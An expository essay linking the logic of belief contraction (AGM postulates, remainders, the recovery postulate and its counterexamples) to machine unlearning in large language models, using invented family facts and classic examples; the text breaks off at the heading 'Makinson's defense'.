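# What removing a belief should mean when retained knowledge still entails it

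## The problem: a deleted fact that still follows from the rest

Belief contraction is the operation of giving up a belief. Philosophers and logicians have studied it since the 1970s as part of belief revision, the theory of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when it has to add or remove one. Machine unlearning is a newer, more practical field. Engineers alter a trained model, now usually a large language model, so that it no longer holds some data or knowledge it acquired in training. The two fields developed separately, but both face the problem that a deleted fact may still follow from the facts that remain.

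A small family is enough to show it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented Camila Flores, her husband Xavier Ross and a boy, Wyatt Ross. Add Wyatt's mother to the facts they used, and there are five sentences on the table:

- *t*: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- *m*: Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- *h*: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- *f*: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
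- *c*: Xavier's child is Wyatt.

The sentence *t* is the target, the one that somebody wants removed. Four rules connect the sentences (the arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and"):

- *m* → *t*
- *h* ∧ *f* → *t*
- *h* ∧ *c* → *t*
- *f* → *c*

The two middle rules are false for stepfamilies, where a woman's husband may well have a child who is not hers. We assume they hold in the example.

If we delete only *t* from the list, we can still derive it from *m* in one step, using the first rule. If we also delete *m*, we can derive it from *h* and *f* together. If we delete *f* too, we can use *c* in its place. Deleting *t* alone therefore shortens the list by one line but removes no knowledge from anyone who can apply a rule about mothers.

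Real models hold some facts that follow from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels: a model may stop recalling that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still hold that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

### Belief sets, belief bases and three operations

Logicians write Cn(A) for the set of everything that follows from a set of sentences A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets three conditions on Cn: every sentence in A is among A's consequences, adding premises never removes a consequence, and drawing consequences from the consequences yields nothing new. Cn must also include whatever ordinary truth-functional logic can derive, but it may include more, so we can build the four family rules into it. With those rules included, *t* belongs to Cn({*m*}).

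If the rules are built in, nobody can give them up. If *m* → *t* were instead one more belief, someone could remove *t* by ceasing to believe that a mother's son is her child. That would be an unreasonable way to forget a fact about Wyatt, but giving up a rule would be more reasonable if it were a shaky generalization, as the stepfamily rules nearly are. Wu and colleagues hold their rules fixed and remove only facts, and the family example does the same.

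A belief set is a set of sentences that contains all its own consequences, so K is a belief set exactly when K = Cn(K). The family's belief set, Cn({*t*, *m*, *h*, *f*, *c*}), is infinite. It contains *t*, but also "either Camila's child is Wyatt or Camila's child is Napoleon" and endless other sentences that no one has ever considered. This makes it absurd as a description of what anyone actually thinks. The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a better reading, in which a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she actually believes it yet.

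A belief base is a set of sentences that someone holds in their own right, and it need not include their consequences. A sentence that follows from the base but isn't in it is a derived belief, held only as long as the base supports it. Different bases can yield the same belief set and still behave differently under change. For example, since *m* implies *t*, the bases {*m*} and {*m*, *t*} have the same consequences. If *m* turns out to be unfounded, someone with the first base also loses *t*, because only *m* supported it, while someone with the second keeps *t* as an independent belief.

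The failed deletion is easier to miss in a base than in a belief set. If we remove only *t* from the belief set K, the remaining set is no longer a belief set, because it contains *m* but not *t*. Closing it under consequence restores K. The base {*m*, *h*, *f*, *c*}, however, is well formed and does not contain *t*, so a clerk who checks only the list will report that the deletion worked. The clerk would have to check the base's consequences to find that it still entails *t*.

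The theory recognizes three operations. *Contraction* by *t*, written K ÷ *t*, replaces K with a part of K that neither contains nor entails *t*. Logical truths are the one exception, because they follow from no premises at all and no removal can get rid of them. *Expansion* by a sentence *p*, written K + *p*, adds *p* and removes nothing. For a belief set the result is Cn(K ∪ {*p*}), and for a base it is the old base with *p* added. *Revision* by *p*, written K \* *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field's history, describes contraction as the operation for an agent that needs to "unlearn" something, so the engineers' word already appears in the logicians' literature.

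After contraction by *t*, the reasoner believes neither *t* nor ¬*t* (not-*t*), so it has no view on whether Wyatt is Camila's child. Coming to believe ¬*t* means adopting a new opinion, which requires a revision. The Levi identity, K \* *p* = (K ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*, connects the two operations. Substituting ¬*t* for *p* gives the order of steps for coming to disbelieve *t*, which are to contract by *t* and then add ¬*t*. A reasoner that skips the contraction, keeping *m* and adding "Camila's child is not Wyatt", has contradictory beliefs, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including *t*.

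### Where the theory came from

The problem first took this form in law. In the early 1980s, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson wrote two papers on what happens to a legal code when its rules change. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, match legal acts to the operations above: promulgating a rule is an expansion, amending the code is a revision, and derogation, the repeal of a rule, is a contraction. Tamargo et al. (2021) describe derogation as eliminating a norm together with whatever part of the code implies it. Repeal is harder when the unwanted rule was never enacted but follows from rules that were. Suppose that a code makes Brasilia the capital of Brazil and requires the federal administration to sit in the capital. It follows that the administration must sit in Brasilia. If the legislature now orders the administration to Rio de Janeiro, that derived rule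 has to be removed, and Maranhão and colleagues point out that this requires removing at least one of the two enacted rules. The order doesn't specify whether to give up Brazil's designated capital, the requirement that the administration sit in the capital, or both.

Programmers had met the same problem in their databases. In 1979 Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that record which statements support which, so that when a premise is withdrawn they can work out which conclusions are still supported. Peter Gärdenfors, meanwhile, had come to belief change from the study of conditional sentences and had proposed postulates that any rational change ought to satisfy. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) combined these lines of work. Its subject, according to its abstract, includes "contracting a theory to eliminate a proposition". The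 paper gave a method for constructing contraction operations and proved that the operations it produces are exactly those that satisfy Gärdenfors's postulates. The theory is called AGM, after the authors' initials, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still places it at the core of the study of belief change.

### Machine unlearning

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it unvetted, and some of what they learn is unwelcome. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys the reasons for removing it. One is privacy, since European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten" and a model can reproduce personal details from its training text. Another is copyright, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles. Models also retain information that is outdated or was always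 wrong. Some knowledge is dangerous, so researchers have built a benchmark of expert-written questions on biological, chemical and computer security to test whether a model has lost it.

The family problem matters more for some of these purposes than for others. For privacy, the supporting facts matter a great deal, because a stranger who deduces that Wyatt is Camila's child has learned it as surely as one who was told. The same is true of a dangerous recipe that someone can piece together from its parts. A publisher who objects to verbatim copying has less to worry about, since no one deduces the wording of a page from the facts it reports.

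The cleanest remedy would be to split the training data into a forget set (the records that should have no influence) and a retain set (everything else), then train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers treat that model as the reference. A method achieves *exact* unlearning if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models retrained this way. But retraining a large model often costs far too much, as Wang and colleagues note, so the usual methods adjust the trained model's parameters instead.

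A request to make a language model forget something may name a fact but no document, and nobody may know which of the billions of sentences in the training text taught the model that fact. In practice, the forget set is then a collection of passages or questions and answers that express the target fact, and the retain set is a sample of what the model should still know. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set assembled for convenience can omit records that contributed to the target.

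The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training computes a loss, which is large when the model gives low probability to the correct text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Gradient ascent instead adjusts them to increase the loss on the forget set, which makes the target text less probable. Because the loss has no upper limit, the process can keep changing the parameters long after the model has stopped producing the target, and the model uses those same parameters for everything else it does. In tests by Wu and colleagues, more steps removed the target more effectively but reduced accuracy on unrelated facts.

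Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits this. Let *r* be the probability that the altered model gives to a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β), where β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. As the text becomes less probable, *r* and the multiplier fall. With β at 0.1, the value that Wu and colleagues used, the multiplier falls slowly and is still about two thirds when the text has become a thousand times less probable.

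Engineers commonly add a second term to either method to penalize the model for getting worse on the retain set. This is sensible, but it can make the family problem worse. If the forget set contains only *t*, the objective doesn't penalize the model for keeping *m*, *h*, *f* or *c*. Facts about the same people are a natural choice for the retain set, and if it includes these four, the added term penalizes the model for losing the sentences from which *t* follows.

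These methods also do not reliably leave a model with no view about the target. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) shows how one small Llama model, after each of a range of unlearning methods, answered one question about what the parents of Hina Ameen, a fictitious author, do for a living. The original model answered that her father is a real estate agent and her mother a doctor. After one method, the model replied "I'm not sure", which is the kind of answer a contraction should produce. After a variant of NPO, it answered that the father was a doctor and the mother a locksmith. In the logician's terms, this is closer to a revision, with a falsehood that no one had asked for replacing the original answer. After a version of gradient ascent, the model produced a string of broken characters, which expresses no belief.

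Even "I'm not sure" is weak evidence of removal, because a model can learn to decline a question while the answer stays recoverable by other means. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish suppressing a response from removing the knowledge behind it. But even if the model has lost the sentence about Hina Ameen's parents, or about Camila's child, the question tests only the target, like the clerk's check of the list. The model could pass while retaining every fact that entails the target. Wu and colleagues call such a removal superficial. In deep unlearning, as they define it, the target can no longer be deduced from the retained facts by a given set of rules.

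So something besides *t* has to go. In the family example, *m* must go because it entails *t* on its own. Then one can either forget that Camila is married to Xavier and keep everything about Xavier and his son, or keep the marriage and forget that Wyatt is Xavier's son. Either is logically sufficient, but each loses a true and harmless piece of knowledge that nobody asked to remove. Which fact should be forgotten, and how much more may a removal take?

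## Minimal change: how to remove a belief and lose as little as possible

One way to remove the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt is to forget everything. Another is to forget only that fact and two others, that Wyatt's mother is Camila and that Camila's husband is Xavier. The smaller removal is plainly better, and Alchourrón and colleagues looked for general conditions that distinguish removals like it from those that needlessly discard beliefs. Belief revision theorists call the principle behind this work *informational economy*: a reasoner should not give up more beliefs than she has to. Logicians disagree about what the principle means and whether the AGM theory follows it.

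### The six postulates

The AGM postulates apply to belief sets, not to bases. From here on, K is a belief set and *p* is the target, whatever sentence that may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six basic postulates for contraction:

- *Closure*: K ÷ *p* = Cn(K ÷ *p*). The result contains all its own consequences.
- *Success*: if *p* ∉ Cn(∅), then *p* ∉ Cn(K ÷ *p*). Unless the target is a logical truth, the result does not entail it.
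- *Inclusion*: K ÷ *p* ⊆ K. The result contains nothing new.
- *Vacuity*: if *p* ∉ Cn(K), then K ÷ *p* = K. If the reasoner did not believe the target, nothing changes.
- *Extensionality*: if *p* ↔ *q* ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ *p* = K ÷ *q*. Contracting by either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result.
- *Recovery*: K ⊆ (K ÷ *p*) + *p*. Adding the target back restores every original belief.

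Deleting only the target from a belief set never satisfies the success postulate, even when the target lacks supports like the facts about Wyatt's family. Suppose someone believes only *p* and its consequences. For any sentence *x*, those consequences include "*p* or *x*" and "*p* or not-*x*". If we delete only *p*, these two remain, and together they entail *p*, because *x* is either true or false and *p* follows in both cases.

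Some critics object to success because a reasoner may refuse to give up certain sentences that are not logical truths. Others object to inclusion because people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else, and inclusion keeps this new information out of the new belief set, where it arguably belongs. Neither objection matters much when the removal is a response to a request. A woman who asks a company to forget her address has given it no reason to think the address is false, and she need not care whether the company wants to keep it.

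Of the six AGM postulates, only recovery does much to prevent needless loss, and it is also the one that logicians dispute most. The other five allow an operation that leaves K alone if *p* is not in it and otherwise discards every belief except the logical truths. The result is closed, lacks *p* and contains nothing new, and removing a logically equivalent belief gives the same result. Recovery rules this operation out because adding *p* back to the logical truths yields only *p* and its consequences, so the reasoner's other beliefs are not restored.

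### Remainders, selection and intersection

Postulates only test a given contraction. To construct one, AGM theory starts with the *remainders* of K, which are the largest subsets of K that do not entail *p*. Adding any other member of K to a remainder would make it entail *p*. Logicians write K ⊥ *p* for the set of all remainders.

The definition also applies to belief bases, such as the family's five sentences. The base {*t*, *m*, *h*, *f*, *c*} has two remainders with respect to *t*, {*h*} and {*f*, *c*}. A remainder can't contain *t* or *m*, or combine *h* with *f* or *c*, because *t* would follow. The set {*f*} doesn't entail *t* either, but it isn't a remainder, because we can add *c* and *t* still doesn't follow.

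For a belief set, the Stanford Encyclopedia has a convenient pair of sentences. Let *p* be "the Liberal Party will support the proposal to subsidize the steel industry", and let *q* be "Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it". Someone believes both, so K = Cn({*p*, *q*}), and now has to give up *p*. There are two remainders:

- Cn({*q*}), in which Smith will vote for the proposal whatever her party does.
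- Cn({*p* ↔ *q*}), in which Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if her party supports it.

We cannot keep both *q* and *p* ↔ *q*, because together they entail *p*. If we count logically equivalent sentences as one, K contains eight sentences, and each remainder contains four of them. We cannot enlarge either remainder, because adding any of the four it lacks brings *p* back.

A *selection function*, written γ, then picks the remainder or remainders most worth keeping. It must pick at least one whenever there are any. (If *p* is a logical truth there are none, and K stays as it was.) The result of the contraction is the intersection of the selected remainders, that is, the beliefs they all share:

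K ÷ *p* = ⋂γ(K ⊥ *p*)

The method is called *partial meet contraction* because *meet* is another word for intersection. Someone who thinks Smith makes up her own mind will select Cn({*q*}) and still expect her vote. Someone who thinks she always follows the party will select Cn({*p* ↔ *q*}). Someone who finds the two equally good will select both and keep only what they have in common, Cn({*p* → *q*}). The reasoner then still believes Smith will vote for the proposal if the party supports it, but has no view about what Smith will do otherwise.

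The two extremes are *maxichoice contraction*, where γ always selects a single remainder, and *full meet contraction*, where γ always selects all of them.

### The same removal in possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every sentence is either true or false. We can represent a belief set by the worlds in which all its beliefs are true. The more someone believes, the fewer worlds she leaves open. Contraction opens more worlds, and to stop believing *p* she has to leave open at least one in which *p* is false. The table shows the four worlds of the steel example, with a dash for each world the reasoner rules out.

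| Party supports it (*p*) | Smith votes for it (*q*) | K | Keep *q* | Keep *p* ↔ *q* | Full meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | open | open | open | open |
| true | false | – | – | – | – |
| false | true | – | open | – | open |
| false | false | – | – | open | open |

Each remainder opens exactly one world in which *p* is false. Full meet contraction opens them all.

The 1985 paper proves that the partial meet contractions are exactly the operations on belief sets that satisfy the six postulates. Logicians call this kind of result a *representation theorem*. When there are finitely many worlds, the table makes it fairly easy to see why the theorem holds. By closure, the result of a contraction corresponds to a set of worlds. Inclusion means that every world open before stays open, and success means that at least one world in which *p* is false is open afterward. Recovery rules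 out opening any new world in which *p* is true, since that world would still be open after we added *p* back, and some old belief would be false in it. So the postulates allow us to open any non-empty set of worlds in which *p* is false, but no other worlds. (If K already leaves some of these open, vacuity allows no change.) Each of these worlds corresponds to one remainder, so choosing worlds amounts to choosing remainders.

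In the steel example, K has six closed subsets that lack *p*. Recovery excludes the three that allow the party to support the proposal while Smith votes against it, such as Cn({*p* ∨ *q*}), the belief that the party will support the proposal or Smith will vote for it. The three that satisfy recovery are the results in the table.

*Belief Revision Theory* (Fouillard, Taha and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the AGM operations in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof.

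### Why the extremes fail

Full meet contraction removes too much. Suppose the person in the steel example also believes that Paris is the capital of France. In some of the worlds where the Liberals don't support the subsidy, the capital is Lyon, and full meet contraction counts those worlds as possible too. She stops believing that Paris is the capital and keeps only the useless conditional "if the Liberals support the subsidy, Paris is the capital of France". In general, she keeps exactly those beliefs that follow from not-*p* alone.

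The result can be just as bad for a base. The two remainders of the family base, {*h*} and {*f*, *c*}, have no member in common, so full meet contraction removes all five facts, including both the marriage and the father rather than just one of them.

Maxichoice contraction has a less obvious fault, which appears when the reasoner later learns that the removed belief is false. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, illustrates it with an agent who believes that one object is on a table (*a*) and that a second is too (*b*), but has no opinion on whether a third is (*c*). Because the agent believes *a*, it also believes "*a* or *c*" and "*a* or not-*c*". These jointly entail *a*, so a contraction by *a* must drop at least one of them.

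Let *a* be the belief that the first object is on the table, and *c* the belief that the third one is. A maxichoice contraction that removes *a* drops exactly one of "*a* or *c*" and "*a* or not-*c*". Suppose the chosen remainder lacks "*a* or *c*". Remainders are as large as possible, so adding this sentence would bring *a* back. The remainder must therefore already entail "if *a* or *c*, then *a*", which is logically equivalent to "*a* or not-*c*". If the agent then learns that the first object is *not* on the table, it concludes that the third is not there either. Had the remainder kept "*a* or *c*" instead, the agent would have concluded that the third object *is* on the table. In both cases, the agent forms an opinion about the third object from news about the first.

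The argument works for any sentence in place of *c*, so after the revision the agent has an opinion on every question its language can express. Alchourrón and Makinson proved this in 1982. Schulte finds it intuitively false that every minimal response to a surprise should settle every possible fact, and this seems right.

The odd opinions appear only in a later revision, but maxichoice contraction is a problem even for someone who only wants a belief removed. It preserves many sentences like "*a* or *c*", which the agent believed only because it believed the target, *a*. A belief base need not contain such sentences. According to Rocha and Wassermann, in *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, maxichoice contraction does not produce results that are too large on belief bases. The family example supports this, since keeping {*f*, *c*} and forgetting the marriage is a sensible way to forget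 that Wyatt is Camila's child.

### What "minimal" might mean

Rocha and Wassermann (2026) call the principle of minimal change undisputed, but find no consensus on how to measure a change. By the simplest standard, set inclusion, a contraction is minimal if no other successful contraction keeps everything it keeps and something more. The postulate of *fullness* expresses this standard: if K contains *x* and K ÷ *p* does not, then adding *x* alone to K ÷ *p* would bring back *p*. This is the literal reading of "give up no belief without need". But fullness characterizes maxichoice contraction, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM) rejected as the general rule for belief sets.

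There was a good reason to reject maxichoice contraction, which keeps a single remainder, but rejecting it meant giving up the principle of losing as little as possible. Whenever the selection function γ selects two or more remainders, their intersection lacks beliefs that the reasoner could have kept without the retained beliefs entailing *p*. *Rationally Choosing Beliefs* (Arló-Costa 2006) concludes that informational economy cannot motivate partial meet contraction, which needs a more sophisticated defence.

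Counting lost sentences doesn't show which contraction loses least, because contracting a belief set usually loses infinitely many. If the language has finitely many possible worlds, we can count equivalent sentences as one, but then every remainder keeps exactly half of K, as in the steel example, and they all tie. On a base, the count can break ties, but repetition can distort it. The remainder {*f*, *c*} has two sentences and {*h*} has one only because Xavier's fatherhood is listed twice, once from each side.

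Isaac Levi proposed to minimize the loss of informational *value* instead, and Arló-Costa develops the proposal. The value V of a belief set cannot fall when the set grows, but it need not rise, because the extra information may be worthless. The obvious candidate for V is one minus the probability that all the beliefs are true, so less probable belief sets score higher. In the steel example, if the four worlds are equally probable, Cn({*q*}) and Cn({*p* ↔ *q*}) both score 1/2. Their intersection leaves three worlds open and scores only 1/4. By this measure, a reasoner with two equally good remainders should always pick one arbitrarily rather than suspend judgement.

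Levi avoids this by adding a condition on V that makes the intersection of equally valuable options as valuable as each of them. Suspending judgement is then optimal, which gives intersection the justification it lacked. Not everyone will grant this condition, which implies that a reasoner who gives up both *q* and *p* ↔ *q* has lost no more value than someone who kept one of them.

Levi also wants more options than the remainders. He allows any closed subset of K that would settle every question if we added not-*p* to it. In terms of worlds, the reasoner comes to regard as possible exactly one world without *p* and as many additional worlds with *p* as she likes. This makes Cn({*p* ∨ *q*}) an option again, but recovery no longer holds. Hansson (2013) raises a related doubt about the options in *Maximal and perimaximal contraction*. He shows that partial meet contraction depends on the condition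 that every logically closed part of the belief set can be the outcome of some contraction, and gives examples in which this is counterintuitive.

There may be no best remainder. A reasoner who values both simplicity and coherence may find that the simpler of two remainders is less coherent. Arló-Costa points out that there may then be no remainder at least as good as all the others, so a selection function that requires one would select nothing. He suggests selecting every remainder that has no better alternative. If the list is finite and the preferences are not circular, this rule always selects at least one remainder, but it tends to select more of them and so to keep fewer beliefs.

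Schulte adapts the standard of *Pareto-optimality* from economics, comparing changes of belief by what they retract and what they add. A change is *Pareto-minimal* if no alternative does less of one without doing more of the other. Suppose that an agent who believes *a* and *b* learns that they are not both true. It might keep *a* and conclude not-*b*, which is a new belief. Or it might give up both and believe only that at least one is false, which adds less but retracts more. Neither change is smaller than the other in both respects, so both are Pareto-minimal.

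A pure removal adds nothing, so only retractions count, and the Pareto standard again yields single remainders. For revisions, the standard is very permissive. The AGM postulates for revision forbid the agent to retract anything when new information is compatible with the old beliefs, but allow any Pareto-minimal trade-off when it conflicts with them. Schulte sees no principled reason for treating the two cases so differently.

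### Rott's charge

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* (2000), the philosopher Hans Rott quotes leading theorists, including himself, saying that belief change should be minimal, and argues that their theories do not follow this principle. The principle is one of his two "dogmas", and the other concerns rankings of beliefs.

The argument rests on a short proof. Suppose K is consistent and contains not-*s*, and the reasoner now learns *s*. Let K′ and K″ be any two different belief sets she might adopt, both consistent and containing *s*. At least one contains a sentence the other lacks. Say *x* is in K″ but not in K′.

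- The sentence "not-*s* or *x*" was in K, because not-*s* was. It is in K″ but not in K′, where it would combine with *s* to give *x*. So K′ has lost an old belief that K″ keeps.
- The sentence "*s* and *x*" was not in K and is not in K′, but it is in K″. So K″ has gained a new belief that K′ has not.

Neither K′ nor K″ is closer to K if we compare, by set inclusion, the sentences on which each differs from K. Since K′ and K″ could be any two candidates, every revision that contradicts old beliefs is minimal, and a reasoner could use the principle to justify whichever she liked. If she cautiously kept only what all the candidates share, she would believe only *s* and its consequences. Rott calls such a revision *amnesic*.

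The most important defence here is that Rott has attacked revision, while minimal change is properly a principle about contraction. A contraction adds no beliefs, so if one candidate contains another, the larger one is clearly the smaller change. Rott accepts this comparison but thinks it does not carry over to revisions. When the reasoner adds *s* to the larger of two contractions, she keeps more old beliefs but also gains more new ones. Rott adds that recovery is at best a partial version of the principle. Recovery keeps out needless worlds where the target is true but does not limit worlds where the target is false, so full meet contraction satisfies it.

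The first half of this reply has little force for someone who only wants to remove a belief, because no revision follows the removal. The second half is harder to dismiss. We can define a minimal removal quite clearly, but the AGM postulates do not require one.

Other defenders appeal to the reasoner's preferences. The representation theorems show that AGM operations always select the best or closest options according to some underlying ordering, which looks like minimization. Rott replies that a step after selection partly undoes it. When options tie, the reasoner must treat them equally, so she keeps only the beliefs they all share and loses others that she could have kept. In effect, AGM theory gives equal treatment of equally good options priority over economy.

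Treating the ordering itself as part of the reasoner's state of mind, and changing it as little as possible, can also lose beliefs unnecessarily. Rott reports a counterexample from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl in which someone with no beliefs learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and finally that Fred is not a bird. If each step changes the ordering as little as possible, she stops believing that Fred is red. Minimizing only the loss of *true* beliefs has the same problem as maxichoice. Rott proves that a revision that contradicts old beliefs can do this only if it leaves the reasoner with an opinion on every question.

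Later work supports much of the charge. Ribeiro and Wassermann (2014), in *Minimal Change in AGM Revision for Non-Classical Logics*, observe that the AGM postulates for revision do not explicitly require minimal change, and that amnesic revision satisfies all of them. Unlike Rott, they want to keep the principle and state it directly. They consider a postulate called *relevance*, which allows a belief to be removed only if it helps produce the conflict. But in classical logic relevance already follows from the AGM postulates, so adding it does not exclude amnesic revision.

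The steel example shows why this reasonable condition has so little effect. Anyone who believes that the Liberals will support the subsidy is also committed to "if Paris is the capital of France, the Liberals will support the subsidy". That conditional and the belief that Paris is the capital of France together entail the target. In a logically closed set, the belief about Paris therefore counts as relevant, and a contraction may discard it.

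## The recovery postulate: should a removed belief bring everything back?

Someone who stops believing that the Liberals will support the steel subsidy may also lose her belief that Paris is the capital of France. Under AGM theory, though, she can always get Paris back, and she doesn't need an atlas to do it. She only has to start believing again that the Liberals will support the subsidy. The recovery postulate guarantees this:

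K ⊆ (K ÷ *p*) + *p*

In ordinary cases the guarantee looks harmless. *Revising the AGM Postulates* (Fermé 1999) repeats Hansson's example of a man who keeps his latchkey in his left pocket. He reaches for it, doesn't find it, and stops believing that he has it on him. Half a second later he finds it and naturally goes back to believing everything he believed before. The difficulty is what a reasoner must keep in the meantime for this to work with every belief.

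### What every removal leaves behind

In partial meet contraction, recovery follows from choosing among remainders, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately. Let *q* be any belief in K, and let X be any remainder.

1. K contains *p* → *q*, because K contains *q* and is closed under consequence.
2. Suppose that X lacks *p* → *q*. Since X is as large as possible, adding *p* → *q* to it would yield *p*.
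3. So X entails (*p* → *q*) → *p*.
4. That sentence is logically equivalent to *p*. If *p* were false, *p* → *q* would be true, because a conditional with a false first part is true, and then *p* would follow after all.
5. So X entails *p*, which no remainder does.

Every remainder therefore contains *p* → *q*, and so does the intersection of any selection of remainders. Adding *p* gives *q*. (If K lacks *p*, or if *p* is a logical truth, the contraction changes nothing and there is nothing to recover.)

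Alchourrón and Makinson published a proof of this kind for maxichoice contraction in 1982, and the philosopher Neil Tennant later called it fallacious. In *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery*, Olsson replies that the second step is justified because remainders are as large as possible, which Tennant overlooked. Tennant also offered a counterexample in which someone who believes only *a* and its consequences gives up "if *b*, then *a*". He thought that only logical truths would be left, so adding the conditional back could not restore *a*. Olsson points out that the belief set also contains "if not-*b*, then *a*", which can stay, and the two conditionals together entail *a*. Tennant's example does work for the belief base {*a*}, which does not contain the second conditional, and recovery does fail for bases.

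In a belief set, then, each lost belief *q* leaves a residue, "if *p*, then *q*". Suppose that we close the family's five facts under consequence, contract by *t* (Camila's child is Wyatt), and choose to lose the marriage and keep Xavier's fatherhood. The reasoner no longer believes that Camila is Wyatt's mother or that Xavier is her husband. It does still believe these two sentences:

- If Camila's child is Wyatt, then Wyatt's mother is Camila.
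- If Camila's child is Wyatt, then Camila's husband is Xavier.

The first is sensible enough, but the second is a strange thing to believe for anyone who doesn't know whom Camila married. Adding *t* restores the belief about the marriage, and so does adding something stronger, such as "Camila has two children, Wyatt and Zoe". Even if nobody asserts anything, a questioner can ask who Camila's husband would be *if* Wyatt were her child, and the reasoner can answer from what it has kept.

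Belief revision theorists could accept these conditionals partly because they don't affect revision. After the contraction, the reasoner adds not-*p*, which implies "if *p*, then *q*", so it doesn't matter whether the contraction kept that conditional. Makinson called any operation that satisfies the other five basic postulates a *withdrawal*, whether or not it satisfies recovery. *Relevance, recovery and recuperation* (Fermé, Garapa and colleagues, 2024) cites his result that among the withdrawals that lead to the same revisions, exactly one is an AGM contraction.

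Conversely, one can define contraction in terms of revision. Under the *Harper identity*, K ÷ *p* = K ∩ (K \* ¬*p*), the reasoner keeps exactly the beliefs that she would still hold after learning that *p* is false. The residue is always kept, because it follows from not-*p*. *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?* reports that, under mild assumptions about the logic, the contractions obtained this way are exactly those that satisfy recovery. This gives recovery reasonable support in a theory mainly concerned with correcting mistakes. In unlearning, however, nobody adds not-*p* afterward, so it matters whether a removal keeps the residue.

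### Who should be able to undo a removal?

Recovery is desirable after a mistaken deletion. If a clerk removes the wrong fact and several others have to go with it, he can restore them all by adding that fact back, without a record of what else was removed.

According to *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, the answer depends on who supplies the belief the second time. Suppose that a source tells an agent that *p* is false and later takes this back. The agent should regain the beliefs it dropped, because its reason for dropping them is gone. If a different source supplies *p*, the original reason for dropping the other beliefs still stands, and the agent has no reason to believe them again. This seems a sensible rule for removal requests too. The office that ordered a deletion should be able to reverse it, but a stranger should not be able to do so just by typing in the deleted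 belief. The recovery postulate cannot make this distinction, because expansion by *p* is the same operation whoever supplies *p*.

For privacy, the harm depends on how much the lost beliefs add to the target. In the family example, someone who already knows that Wyatt is Camila's child can learn whom she married, but nobody asked to remove that fact. The leak is much worse when the target is general and the lost beliefs are specific. Suppose that Camila asks a company to forget that she has any children. The company's system must also give up the belief that Wyatt is her child, because it entails the target. Under recovery, the system keeps "if Camila has a child, Wyatt is her child". A neighbor who sees a child seat in her car and concludes that she has a child can then use the system to learn the boy's name.

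Hazardous knowledge has the same structure. Contracting by "at least one compound on this list is a nerve agent" leaves "if any compound on this list is a nerve agent, it is the seventh". The person who asks will usually suspect that one of them is, and can then infer which one. For both purposes, removal should delete the conditional as well as the target. No unlearning method in use computes an AGM contraction, so whether a trained model retains anything like these conditionals is an empirical question. Relearning experiments provide evidence on it.

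### Cleopatra, George and the coin

The neighbor's question has the same form as the best-known counterexample to recovery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When a knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a historical novel, she gives up her belief that Cleopatra had a child. A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. It seems reasonable for her to accept this without believing anything about whether the child was a son or a daughter. Recovery, however, requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both.

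The reader at first rules out the possible worlds in which Cleopatra had only a son, only a daughter, or no children. An AGM contraction by "Cleopatra had a child" can make only the last case possible again, because Cleopatra had a child in the other two. The reader therefore ends up believing that Cleopatra had a son if and only if she had a daughter, which is an odd thing to conclude from learning that a book is fiction.

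Reinhard Niederée found a more general form of the problem, which Fermé reports. Let *a* be any belief and *b* any sentence, believed or not. After a contraction by "*a* or *b*", learning *b* restores *a*, because "if *a* or *b*, then *a*" remains and implies "if *b*, then *a*". So if the reader gives up "Cleopatra had a son or Mark Antony once had a cold", learning that Antony once had a cold will convince her that Cleopatra had a son.

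In another of Hansson's examples, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and hence that he is a criminal. New information makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Under recovery, she still believes that if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer. When she then learns that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, she has to conclude again that he is a mass murderer. In Fermé's arithmetical version, someone believes that a number is divisible by 6, and so by 2. She gives up the belief that it is divisible by 2, and then learns that it is divisible by 8. She now has to conclude that it is divisible by 24, although nothing she has learned rules out 8 or 16.

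In the simplest example, from Isaac Levi, an agent believes that someone tossed a coin and that it landed heads. She then gives up the belief that anyone tossed it, and with it the belief that it landed heads. If she later learns that there was a toss after all, recovery requires her to believe again that the coin landed heads. With only three possible worlds (heads, tails and no toss), the AGM postulates allow just one contraction, in which she accepts "no toss" as possible but still rules out "tails". Most people would say that anyone unsure whether there was a toss should be at least as unsure about how it came out.

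### Makinson's defense

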